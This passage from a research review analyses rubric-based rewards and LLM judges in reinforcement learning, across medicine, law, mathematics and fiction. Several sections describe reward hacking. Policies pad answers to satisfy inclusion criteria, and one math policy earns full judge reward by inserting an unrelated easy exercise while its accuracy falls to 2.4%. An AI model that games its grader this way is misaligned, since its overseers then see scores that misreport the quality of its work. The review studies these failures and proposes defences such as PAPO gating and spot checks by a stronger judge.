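|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
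| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The contents of the rubrics may explain this separation. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of credit that the policy earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

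However, the instructions for the comparison without a rubric favoured the shorter answers, because judges were told to score a response listing many items with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, with the lowest rating for five or more, so a long answer could score worse than a short one with the same proportion of false claims. When the policy's rubric score for included content rose on a given prompt, the number of false claims tended to rise too (a correlation of 0.20), but their share of all claims did not (−0.01). Extra false claims can still harm a patient, but the lower rating doesn't mean that the policy's individual claims had become less reliable.

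The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 407 of 718 (57%) and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The policy was the same, so better training rubrics can't explain the difference. Answer length may explain it, since the policy's answers to these prompts were 1.7 times as long as the original model's, rather than 2.8 times.

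Training with a stronger judge also reduced the decline in overall ratings given without a rubric. In medicine, this rating fell by 2.26 after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. No people rated these answers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults or changing the weights, but they haven't tested either remedy.

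### Full marks with almost no right answers

On mathematics problems, a checker can show how far a rubric score has drifted from correctness. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 problems with known answers. One of their rewards came only from a judge, GPT-OSS-20B, which saw a reference solution and applied the same short rubric to every problem. It gave 1 for a completely correct solution, 0.5 for a generally correct one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal errors.

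This worked for the first 300 steps, as accuracy on the OlympiadBench test rose to 44.0%, close to the 46.3% that a policy trained on exact answers eventually reached. Then responses grew longer while accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, and the training reward climbed to its maximum of 1.0.

Tan and colleagues sampled a late checkpoint's responses to five problems, three for each. One problem was to find all positive integers n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1. In all three responses, the policy began with real work on the problem, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens it switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it, and boxed its answer, 2. The policy trained on exact answers solved the original problem all three times. On the easier problems, the collapsed policy did about as well as the others. This pattern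 resembles the calculation above, in which false credit dominates where right answers are rare.

Tests before training gave little warning that rubric scores and true quality would separate. Three people graded 500 responses from the untrained model, and the judge matched their majority grade on 91.2%. Agreement was 94.6% on the 332 responses with right answers, which implies only about 85% on the 168 with wrong answers, where false credit can start. None of the 500 came from a policy that had learned to insert an easy exercise, so the sample couldn't show how the judge would grade responses that did.

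Tan and colleagues think that the judge mistakenly gave credit to a few long, wrong responses and that GRPO then amplified their style. The judge's context limit may have contributed, because the problem, the reference solution, the response and the judge's analysis all had to fit in 8,192 tokens. Responses averaged about 6,500 tokens, which left little space for the analysis.

### Restricting what rubric credit can do

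The simplest protection is to multiply the rubric score by the checker's result, so that a wrong answer gets zero reward. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this prevented the collapse but hardly improved on exact answers, peaking at 46.7% instead of 46.3%.

Their own method, PAPO, computes two advantages and adds them. The first comes from the exact answer and compares all responses in the group. The second comes from the rubric score and compares only the right ones; wrong responses get zero for this part. Suppose that four of eight responses are right and that two of these have a rubric score of 1 and two have 0.5. The two methods then give these advantages:

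| Response | Multiplied rewards | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, rubric score 1 | +1.51 | +2 |
| Right, rubric score 0.5 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −1 |

PAPO puts more distance between good and mediocre solutions. It also keeps the rubric signal when every answer is right, as multiplication does if the rubric scores differ. A wrong response never benefits from fooling the judge. PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 49.6% when the researchers normalized the rubric part over all eight responses instead of only the right ones. It also beat exact-answer rewards by 5.2 points with SmolLM3-3B, one of the few policies in this literature from outside the Qwen family.

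Tan and colleagues tested whether any additional signal among right responses would have had the same effect. When they replaced the rubric scores with random ones, accuracy peaked at about 43%, compared with 45.0% for the matching exact-answer run. Rewarding length among right responses raised accuracy to 47.0%, but it fell to 40.5% by the end of training. When length also counted for wrong responses, accuracy collapsed to 1.7%. PAPO finished at 49.7% in the same comparison. The content of the rubric scores therefore mattered, as did applying them only to right responses.

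PAPO doesn't protect correct responses from the judge's mistakes. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct, and the judge scores six of them 1 and the seventh 0.5. The seventh then gets a total advantage of −2.07, while the wrong response gets −2.65. A single score of 0.5 can therefore push the policy away from a correct solution almost as strongly as from a wrong one.

Xie and colleagues also normalize the two parts separately, but in their method a wrong response can still earn rubric credit for individual steps. They believe ordinary response-level rubric rewards encourage self-correction loops, in which a policy keeps rewriting and rechecking its steps without reaching a conclusion. On AIME 2025, 48.1% of responses from the policy trained with the response-level reward contained such loops, compared with 26.5% from the policy trained with step-level credit. This difference doesn't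 show that the response-level rubric caused the loops, because the untrained model may have looped just as often.

All three methods rely on a checker. For tasks without one, the nearest equivalent is the gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which cancels the whole reward if a response fails an essential criterion. But the judge decides whether the response meets that criterion, so a response that fools the judge there still receives the rest of its credit.

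### Twelve judges and their policies

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a judge's accuracy was less closely tied to the quality of the policy it trained than the results so far suggest. Those results favor training with the most accurate judge a developer can afford. They screened 52 models as judges and selected twelve to train Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks came from HealthBench and from the finance and legal parts of PRBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by professionals. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the trained policies and also provided the reference verdicts for measuring each judge's agreement.

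The table shows some results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on hard HealthBench tasks. The values of J, Youden's index, are approximate and were calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall.

| Training judge | F1 against reference | J | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
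| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | – | 0.16 |

Agreement is enough to identify the worst judge but is little help in ranking the others. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B have the same F1, yet the policy trained with Gemma was as good as any, while the one trained with Qwen ended up far worse than the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain this collapse, which occurred at all three policy sizes. Qwen3 8B failed to return a usable verdict on 8.2% of criteria in the screening test, which may have contributed.

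LFM2 24B fits the theory of random error better. Its J is close to 0, where the reward stops favouring right verdicts over wrong ones. The largest policy still improved slightly with this reward on hard tasks, but the two smaller ones got worse, and the smallest ended up writing responses of about one token.

The claim that a cheap judge is good enough rests on two ways of choosing one. Compared with using the best judge for each task set, always using Gemma 4 26B lost an average of 1.0 point, and using the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy lost an average of 2.7 points. The second method lost 6.2 points on the full HealthBench set, where it captured only 46% of the available improvement. The researchers picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing which policies did well, so a developer with a new task might not have chosen it.

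### How far the two judge studies conflict

A cheap judge need not be weak, so Mahmoud and colleagues' warning about weak judges is compatible with Plesner and colleagues' recommendation of cheap ones. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical verdicts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, compared with 82.9% for GPT-4o-mini. It was also the cheapest of the judges listed with prices in Plesner and colleagues' study. Newer small models can be both cheaper and more accurate than an older one that developers still use out of habit.

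Agreement figures from the two studies also aren't on the same scale. GPT-OSS-20B's agreement on HealthBench was only 81% to 84% in the second study, which used different responses, criteria, reference models and grading instructions. Because both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B, it can serve as a rough common reference point. GPT-4o-mini was 7.5 points below it in the first study's medical test. The nearest equivalent in the second study is Ministral 14B, which was 9 points below it on hard tasks. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Ministral 14B scored 5 points below the best policy, while the policy trained with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge finished 3.9 points behind. The losses from using a weak judge are therefore similar, even though one group describes them as reward hacking and the other as tolerable.

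Training length explains more of the contrast. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their HealthBench policies after about 100 steps of 120 prompts each, while Mahmoud and colleagues trained for 475 steps of roughly 130 prompts. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the weak-judge policy was only 1.2 points behind on HealthBench at step 100, and its score didn't decline until after step 200. Had they stopped at step 100, they too could have concluded that the weak judge was good enough.

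The two studies differ on whether agreement should decide the choice of judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained with only two judges, from opposite ends of the range, so they couldn't have seen the irregular order that Plesner and colleagues found among judges in between. Some of that irregularity may be noise, since Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat their runs under controlled conditions and tested HealthBench policies on only 140 tasks. When they left out the Qwen3 8B judge, which had produced an unexplained collapse, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of judge. With that judge included, no measure of agreement or error they tried accounted for more than about 10% for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

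Reward hacking, unlike a collapse of that kind, may not be visible in the scores. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement only on fixed responses and acknowledge that they didn't run a dedicated test for reward hacking. Their final graders used the same kind of rubric as the training judges, so they would have missed answers that satisfied the rubric but were worse overall. Their results do show signs of the length problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found. With every judge, PRBench responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, the limit cut off 35% to 96% of responses, depending on the run. The 96% came from a finance run with GPT-OSS-120B, one of the judges with the highest agreement, and that policy had the second-lowest score.

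Developers can combine a cheap judge with occasional checks by a strong one. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading all 96,000 responses in a HealthBench run costs about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. For $40, Opus could grade 300 fresh responses from one checkpoint, enough for the kind of comparison that revealed the weak judge's growing errors. Grading them a second time without the rubric would also catch answers that score well only because of what the rubric leaves out.

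## Whether rubric scores get noisier or more biased as tasks become more open-ended

Most tasks without a checker are more open-ended than a mathematics problem, so a rubric that tracks correctness in mathematics may do worse on them. Its scores could become noisier, with more random errors, or more biased, with more credit for features such as length. Published comparisons don't show that noise rises steadily as tasks become more open-ended. There is a stronger case that bias grows, mainly because a more open-ended task has more relevant criteria that the rubric writer could leave out.

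### Three parts of open-endedness

An open-ended task can differ from a mathematics problem in three ways that researchers can measure separately:

- the number of different answers that are acceptable;
- the share of criteria that a judge can check against the text of the response or an established fact;
- the extent to which experts agree on the criteria and their weights.

A task can have many possible answers without people disagreeing about how to judge them, and the reverse is also possible. A program can check whether a poem has 14 lines and no letter "z", even though countless poems would qualify. The question of whether a frail patient should have an operation has only two possible answers, but surgeons may disagree about which considerations matter most.

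Disagreement over weights can reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose one response to a parent gives the correct dose of a medicine but no warning signs, and another lists the warning signs but gives no dose. A doctor who weights the dose at 5 and the warning signs at 3 prefers the response with the dose. A colleague with the opposite weights prefers the other response, although the two doctors agree on which criteria each response meets.

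The same question can be more or less open-ended. One example is how much paracetamol to give a feverish child who weighs 12 kilograms, at 15 milligrams per kilogram. The answer is 180 milligrams.

| Form | Task | Errors that enter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick the dose from four options | A guess earns full credit one time in four; the answer key may be wrong |
| Short answer | Write the dose | A checker may reject "7.5 ml" of a syrup with 120 mg per 5 ml, which is the same dose |
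| Explained answer | Give the dose and the reasoning | Points for explanation can outweigh a wrong dose; the judge may miss an unsound step |
| Advice to a parent | Say what to do for the child | The rubric may omit something important; experts may weight the criteria differently; the parent may have left out a vital fact |

A program could still check the dose in the advice if the parent mentions the child's weight. But if the child is only a few weeks old, telling the parent to seek urgent medical care matters more than any dose. A rubric with no criterion for urgent care would rank the responses badly even with a perfect judge.

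### How often experts agree

Model judges can look noisy because the people they are compared with disagree with each other. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had language models and pairs of experts grade responses to 101 tasks in law and finance. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa was 0.589 between two experts, while between a model and an expert it averaged 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

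The table lists these figures alongside the mathematics results from earlier sections. It also includes a kappa for creative writing that *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites from a 2023 study.

| Task | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for mathematics solutions | – | 0.76 |
| Marks for olympiad proofs (weighted kappa) | 0.76 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
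| Criteria for law and finance | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| Creative writing | About 0.6 | – |

People agree more on mathematics than on professional advice, but hardly more on professional advice than on fiction, even though fiction seems much more subjective. Kappa also depends on how many of the cases are borderline, so small differences between rows mean little. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the weak judge agreed with the panel less often in science (75.8%) than in medicine (82.9%), which also counts against a simple decline in agreement as tasks become more open-ended.

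Judges' agreement with experts, measured by macro-F1, hardly varies among professional fields. It was 0.77 to 0.80 in law and finance for Akyürek and colleagues' judges, and 0.79 to 0.81 in medicine and science for the frontier models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel.

Disagreement among experts limits what such tests can measure. Suppose that every criterion has a true verdict, that responses meet half of the criteria, and that experts err independently. A kappa of 0.589 then means that two experts agree on 79% of verdicts and that each is wrong on about 12%. Even a perfect judge would reach a kappa of only 0.77 with either expert, so GPT-4.1's 0.605 should be compared with 0.77, not 1. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 errs on about 11% of verdicts. But if experts disagree because they hold different standards, no true verdict exists, and more gradings only improve the estimate of the majority's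 view.

PRBench's experts agreed much more about the criteria than about how to apply them. An independent expert who reviewed the finished rubrics accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. But accepting a colleague's criterion is easier than thinking of it, and two experts who wrote rubrics separately might have chosen different criteria and weights. When experts applied the criteria, their verdicts often differed, even though the instructions required criteria objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict.

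Reviewing finished verdicts can also hide disagreement, because reviewers may accept a plausible verdict even when they would have decided differently themselves. Plesner and colleagues had two people with expertise in rubric data check 50 HealthBench verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, and neither found an error. With only 50 verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%.

### What physicians disagree about

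*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) finds that missing information multiplied the odds of physicians disagreeing by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity left them almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 1.01). If physicians disagreed on 20% of cases with enough information, an odds ratio of 2.55 would mean they disagreed on 39% of cases with missing information. This is evidence against openness itself causing noise, because physicians should then disagree most where medicine has no settled answer.

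Subjective, value-laden wording in a criterion also explained little of the variation, at 1.2%. Which physician did the grading accounted for 2.4% and which criterion they graded for 15.8%, while 81.8% was specific to the individual case. Even missing information accounted for only about 3%, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. A developer therefore can't remove most of the noise by rewording a few vague criteria or excluding a few eccentric graders.

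Physicians disagreed most about responses of middling quality. Part of this pattern is mechanical, because nearly unanimous verdicts on very good or very bad responses leave little room for disagreement. The pattern still matters for GRPO, since if a policy's responses to a prompt are all middling, the advantages depend on the differences that experts find hardest to judge.

### The same judges on objective and subjective criteria

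Comparisons between separate studies mix the effect of open-endedness with differences in judges and methods. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reduces this problem by using the same twelve judges on three benchmarks. IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. In LiveCodeBench, each criterion is a test that the submitted code must pass, and the judge has to decide whether it does by reading the code. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria, many of them subjective.

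No program can determine the correct verdicts for HealthBench, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five of the judges as the reference. The averages below exclude those five because each would be compared partly with its own verdicts.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 89% | 74% | 77% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 97% | 86% |
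| Average of the seven judges outside the panel | 87% | 76% | 80% |

The average judge was least accurate on code, even though a test result is as objective as a criterion can be. Tracing a program by hand is difficult, and weak judges did it badly. GPT-5 was most accurate on code and least accurate on HealthBench, but part of that gap may come from cases where it was right and the weaker panel was wrong. A judge's error rate depends directly on how easily it can check a criterion, rather than on how objective the criterion is.

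Shen and colleagues also used one method on both JudgeBench's hard questions and more open-ended tasks, which came from a collection of human preferences in ordinary chats. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better of two responses.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
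| Refined and reweighted | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Poor rubrics, written from the prompt alone, lowered performance by about 12 points on both the hard questions and the preferences. Good rubrics raised it by 17.7 points on the hard questions and 6.6 on the preferences. With Llama 3.1-405B as the judge and rubric writer, the gains were 7.4 and 4.0 points. Disagreement among people may explain part of the smaller gains on the preferences, because no judge can predict preferences that vary at random from one person to the next.

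### How accurate a judge of fiction has to be

Even a noisy judge can improve a policy. Motwani and colleagues call the improvement available from such a judge the generation-verification gap: the average quality of the response that a judge picks from several, minus the average quality of a single response. For two responses, they prove that

gap = D × S

where D is the average difference in quality between two of the policy's responses to a prompt, and S is how far the judge's chance of picking the better one exceeds 50%, with larger differences counting for more. They also show that a small training step on pairwise comparisons raises average quality in proportion to this gap.

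Suppose a policy solves a mathematics problem in half its attempts. Two attempts differ in correctness half the time, so D is 0.5, and a judge that picks the correct attempt 90% of the time has an S of 0.4. The gap is 0.20. If two stories differ in quality by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time, the gap is only 0.02. Open-endedness can therefore slow learning by making good responses harder to recognize and by making responses more similar in quality. Random errors by the judge move S toward zero, while systematic errors can make it negative, in which case training makes the policy worse.

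To test whether the gap exists in fiction, Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B write several stories per prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half of the time, and more often as the number of stories grew. People also preferred stories from a policy trained on such comparisons to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which suggests that GPT-5.2's preference doesn't merely reflect a taste the models share. The three annotators were unanimous on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had to choose one story, two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average, close to the 79% calculated above for experts in law and finance.

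The training method adds criteria gradually and has the frozen original model compare responses in pairs, one criterion at a time. The table compares this method with two that use absolute scores as rewards, one that uses the whole rubric from the start and one that also adds criteria gradually. Every policy began as Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Fiction: wins against original | Fiction: rubric score | HealthBench: gain |
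|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, whole rubric | 57.5% | 48.5 | 8.3% |
| Absolute scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 49.8 | 13.4% |
| Pairwise comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 50.1 | 14.6% |

When criteria were added gradually, switching from absolute scores to comparisons raised the win rate in fiction by 18.2 points but added little on HealthBench. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to health criteria being easier to verify. For example, a judge can check whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, but whether a story has a clear plot structure is a matter of opinion. If they are right, an absolute score for a subjective criterion would be unreliable, while a comparison might still be sound.

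The form of the final test could also explain the result. The fiction win rate comes from pairwise comparisons, as does the reward that did best on it, while HealthBench uses absolute rubric scores. On a fiction benchmark with absolute scores, the two gradual methods differed by only 0.3 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that subjective criteria made absolute rewards less useful.

All three comparisons vary more than how open-ended the tasks are. The fiction and medicine tasks also differ in subject and final test, and the other two studies compare sets of questions that also differ in difficulty. None of them makes the same question gradually more open-ended while keeping a known answer.

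### What the rubric leaves out

The task affects bias more directly than noise, because an open request doesn't list everything its author wants. Chen and colleagues' survey cites ResearchRubrics, a research-report benchmark whose criteria were written by experts. Of these criteria, 39.4% are implicit, meaning users expect them without stating them. A rubric writer who turns only the stated request into criteria would miss all the implicit ones. By contrast, when the paracetamol question is asked in short-answer form, the one criterion that matters is obvious.

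Models seem to be worse than people at supplying the unstated criteria. Chen and colleagues describe a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' criteria focused on surface features such as format and length and neglected others, such as whether a request was feasible or safe. Giving the models more computation did not close the gap. Careful revision may work better. The survey also cites a medical study in which model-written rubrics, after several rounds of refinement, ranked responses about as consistently as physicians did.

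Motwani and colleagues isolated the effect of missing criteria by training policies on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked near step 100 and then declined. When they trained on the whole rubric with absolute scores, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate did not consistently improve. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar result in medicine, where judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the original model when they did not.

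Missing or badly weighted criteria can make a rubric's total score misleading even when graders apply each criterion well. In a study of expert legal work that Chen and colleagues cite, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with response quality, compared with 0.908 for pairwise comparisons. Yet judges on PRBench agreed with experts about individual criteria, including legal ones, as often as experts agreed with each other. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different rubrics and responses. But together they suggest that developers shouldn't assume a rubric ranks responses correctly just because judges grade its individual criteria reliably.

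A more general argument against fixed rubrics rests on a proof, cited by Chen and colleagues, that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true reward is uncorrelated with the rubric's score. The argument is weaker than it sounds because the proof doesn't show that people's actual goals resemble that reward. The proof also assumes the criteria stay the same across tasks, whereas many training rubrics are specific to one prompt.

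### Length and completeness

Criteria that reward including content favour long answers, and open-ended tasks have more content to include. Adding a paragraph after "180 mg" can't raise the score of a short-answer response, whereas each paragraph added to advice for a parent might satisfy another criterion.

The rewards that Shen and colleagues derived from refined rubrics seem to have had this kind of effect. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the trained Qwen3-4B policy gained 16.0 points on instruction following and 12.5 on completeness, but only 5.5 on accuracy. These figures don't prove that the reward was biased, because a 4-billion-parameter model can more easily learn to cover another topic than acquire the medical knowledge to be right about it.

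Length alone doesn't guarantee a high score. On PRBench's finance tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B with much shorter responses. But these models were not trained on PRBench. When Plesner and colleagues trained policies on its rubrics, responses became much longer with every judge they used.

Negative criteria can counteract this incentive. PRBench's weights run from −10 to 10, so a response can lose points for, say, discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. But experts have to anticipate the irrelevant material, because a criterion against discussing one section doesn't penalize a digression about another.

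### Judges that favour their own model family

Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing how often a judge wrongly marks failed criteria as met. They divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For the seven judges outside the HealthBench panel, the median ratio was 1.05 on IFEval, 1.54 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench.

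By this measure, self-preference was strongest on objective criteria that are hard to check. GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20, partly because it made few errors on other models' programs. A judge that accepted 0.5% of other models' failing programs and 10% of its own would have the same ratio. The HealthBench ratios are probably too low, because the panel that supplied the reference verdicts included a model from every judge's family. If each panel model favours outputs from its own family, the measure counts some of that bias as correct.

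In HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria on communication, global health and emergency referrals, and weak for instruction following, where criteria are easier to verify. This is the best evidence that subjective criteria leave more room for bias, although emergency referral isn't obviously subjective. Self-preference was also somewhat stronger for negative criteria, which might otherwise restrain padding. Compared with the panel's scores, and allowing for each model's general leniency, GPT-5 added 4 to 5 points out of 100 to its own overall score, and the small Gemma 3 4B added nearly 11.

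Self-preference harms model rankings more than it harms GRPO, because favouring all of a single policy's responses equally leaves the advantages unchanged. But Pombal and colleagues define self-preference only on failed criteria, so it also weakens the signal. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of other models' failures and 15% of its own, and wrongly rejects 10% of successes in both cases, J falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The danger is greater when some of the policy's responses resemble the judge's own writing more than others do, because the judge then rewards a feature that the policy can learn.

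Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen policies with Qwen3 8B as the judge, and the policies collapsed. Self-preference probably doesn't explain this, because a policy trained with the larger Qwen3 Next 80B as the judge did well, and Motwani and colleagues successfully trained Qwen policies with the original version of each policy as its judge.

Developers can reduce self-preference by combining judges from different families. On IFEval, a majority vote of five judges reduced it but did not eliminate it. Developers should also avoid using the same model to write and apply the rubric. Chen and colleagues cite ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, where doing this inflated scores in a way that human-written rubrics did not.

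### The argument from checkable tasks

Developers who rely on rubrics for open-ended tasks often make an inference from tasks with known answers. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. On tasks with known answers, rubric scores match those answers.
2. Developers use the same procedure on tasks without known answers.
3. The errors of that procedure have the same causes on both kinds of task.

The conclusion is that rubric scores also deserve trust on tasks without known answers.

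The evidence for premise 1 is mixed. When at least one software patch passed the tests, a rubric picked a passing patch 79% of the time, but a mathematics policy earned full rubric marks while its accuracy was 2.4%. Much of the supporting evidence also concerns verdicts on individual criteria. Plesner and colleagues point out that agreement on unweighted criteria doesn't show whether the weighted totals give competing responses the right relative advantages.

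Premise 2 is often false. Many of the successful rubrics for mathematics and code drew on known answers or test results, which open-ended tasks don't have. A stronger model can supply much of the same information even without a known answer. When Shen and colleagues built their refined rubrics from GPT-4o's own sample responses, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3%. Adding samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 73.3%, so about 11 of the 17.7 points gained over the judge without a rubric depended on Gemini's samples. Some of those samples probably contained the right answer, but a request for advice has no single right answer for a sample to contain.

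Premise 3 holds for some errors. For example, a judge can mark a two-part criterion as met when only one part is, whether it is grading a physics solution or a letter to a patient. Other errors occur mainly on one kind of task. Judges misgrade code because they can't trace a long program, a problem that doesn't arise with advice about a fever. Grading advice is harder because of missing facts, unstated criteria and disagreement over how much each criterion should count. When a task has a known answer, a developer can limit the harm from badly chosen criteria by giving the answer more than half of the total weight. This isn't an option when no single criterion should decide the score.

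A judge that can reliably tell whether an exam answer states a given dose can probably also tell whether advice to parents states it. A developer can therefore test a judge's verdicts on explicit, factual criteria against known answers, then reuse the judge for similar criteria in other tasks. This test doesn't validate the choice of criteria, their weights or the total score.

Chen and colleagues cite a study that compared rubric scores with a real outcome, the rate at which conversations led to sales. Some parts of the rubric predicted this rate well, while others had almost no relation to it and diluted the total score. A sale is a poor definition of a good answer, but comparing scores with real outcomes can sometimes reveal an irrelevant criterion on which all graders agree.

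### Experiments that would separate noise from bias

To test the effect of openness directly, researchers could write several hundred questions with known answers in each of the four forms used for the paracetamol question. They would hide the answers from the rubric writer and the judge, then measure for each form how often the judge is wrong about the central fact, how often its verdict changes when it regrades the same response, and how often a response with the right fact outscores one with the wrong fact in the same group.

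If the judge makes more errors about the dose in the advice than in the short answer, longer or more varied text makes even a factual criterion harder to apply. If the error rate stays the same but answers with wrong doses outscore those with right ones more often, the other criteria and their weights are the cause. The researchers would need about 1,100 independent pairs for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correctly ordered pairs from 80% to 75%.

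Researchers need a different test for missing criteria, because a response can give the right dose and still be bad advice. They could delete 20% or 40% of the criteria from expert-written rubrics and measure how often the ranking of responses within a group changes. They should compare random deletions with deletions of only implicit criteria, since a rubric writer is more likely to overlook those. They could also add true but irrelevant sentences to a response. If its score rises, the judge or the rubric rewards length.

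To measure agreement about standards, several experts would have to independently write criteria and weights for the same prompts. Each expert could then grade the same responses using every rubric. Comparing different experts' grades under the same rubric would show how much they disagree about verdicts, while comparing one expert's grades under different rubrics would show how much the choice of criteria and weights matters.

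Experts may disagree less if the prompts contain more information. In HealthBench, experts disagreed more when prompts lacked information, but this correlation doesn't prove that the missing information caused the disagreement. Researchers could test this by giving half of the experts a parent's message about a sick child and the other half the same message with the child's age, weight and symptoms added.
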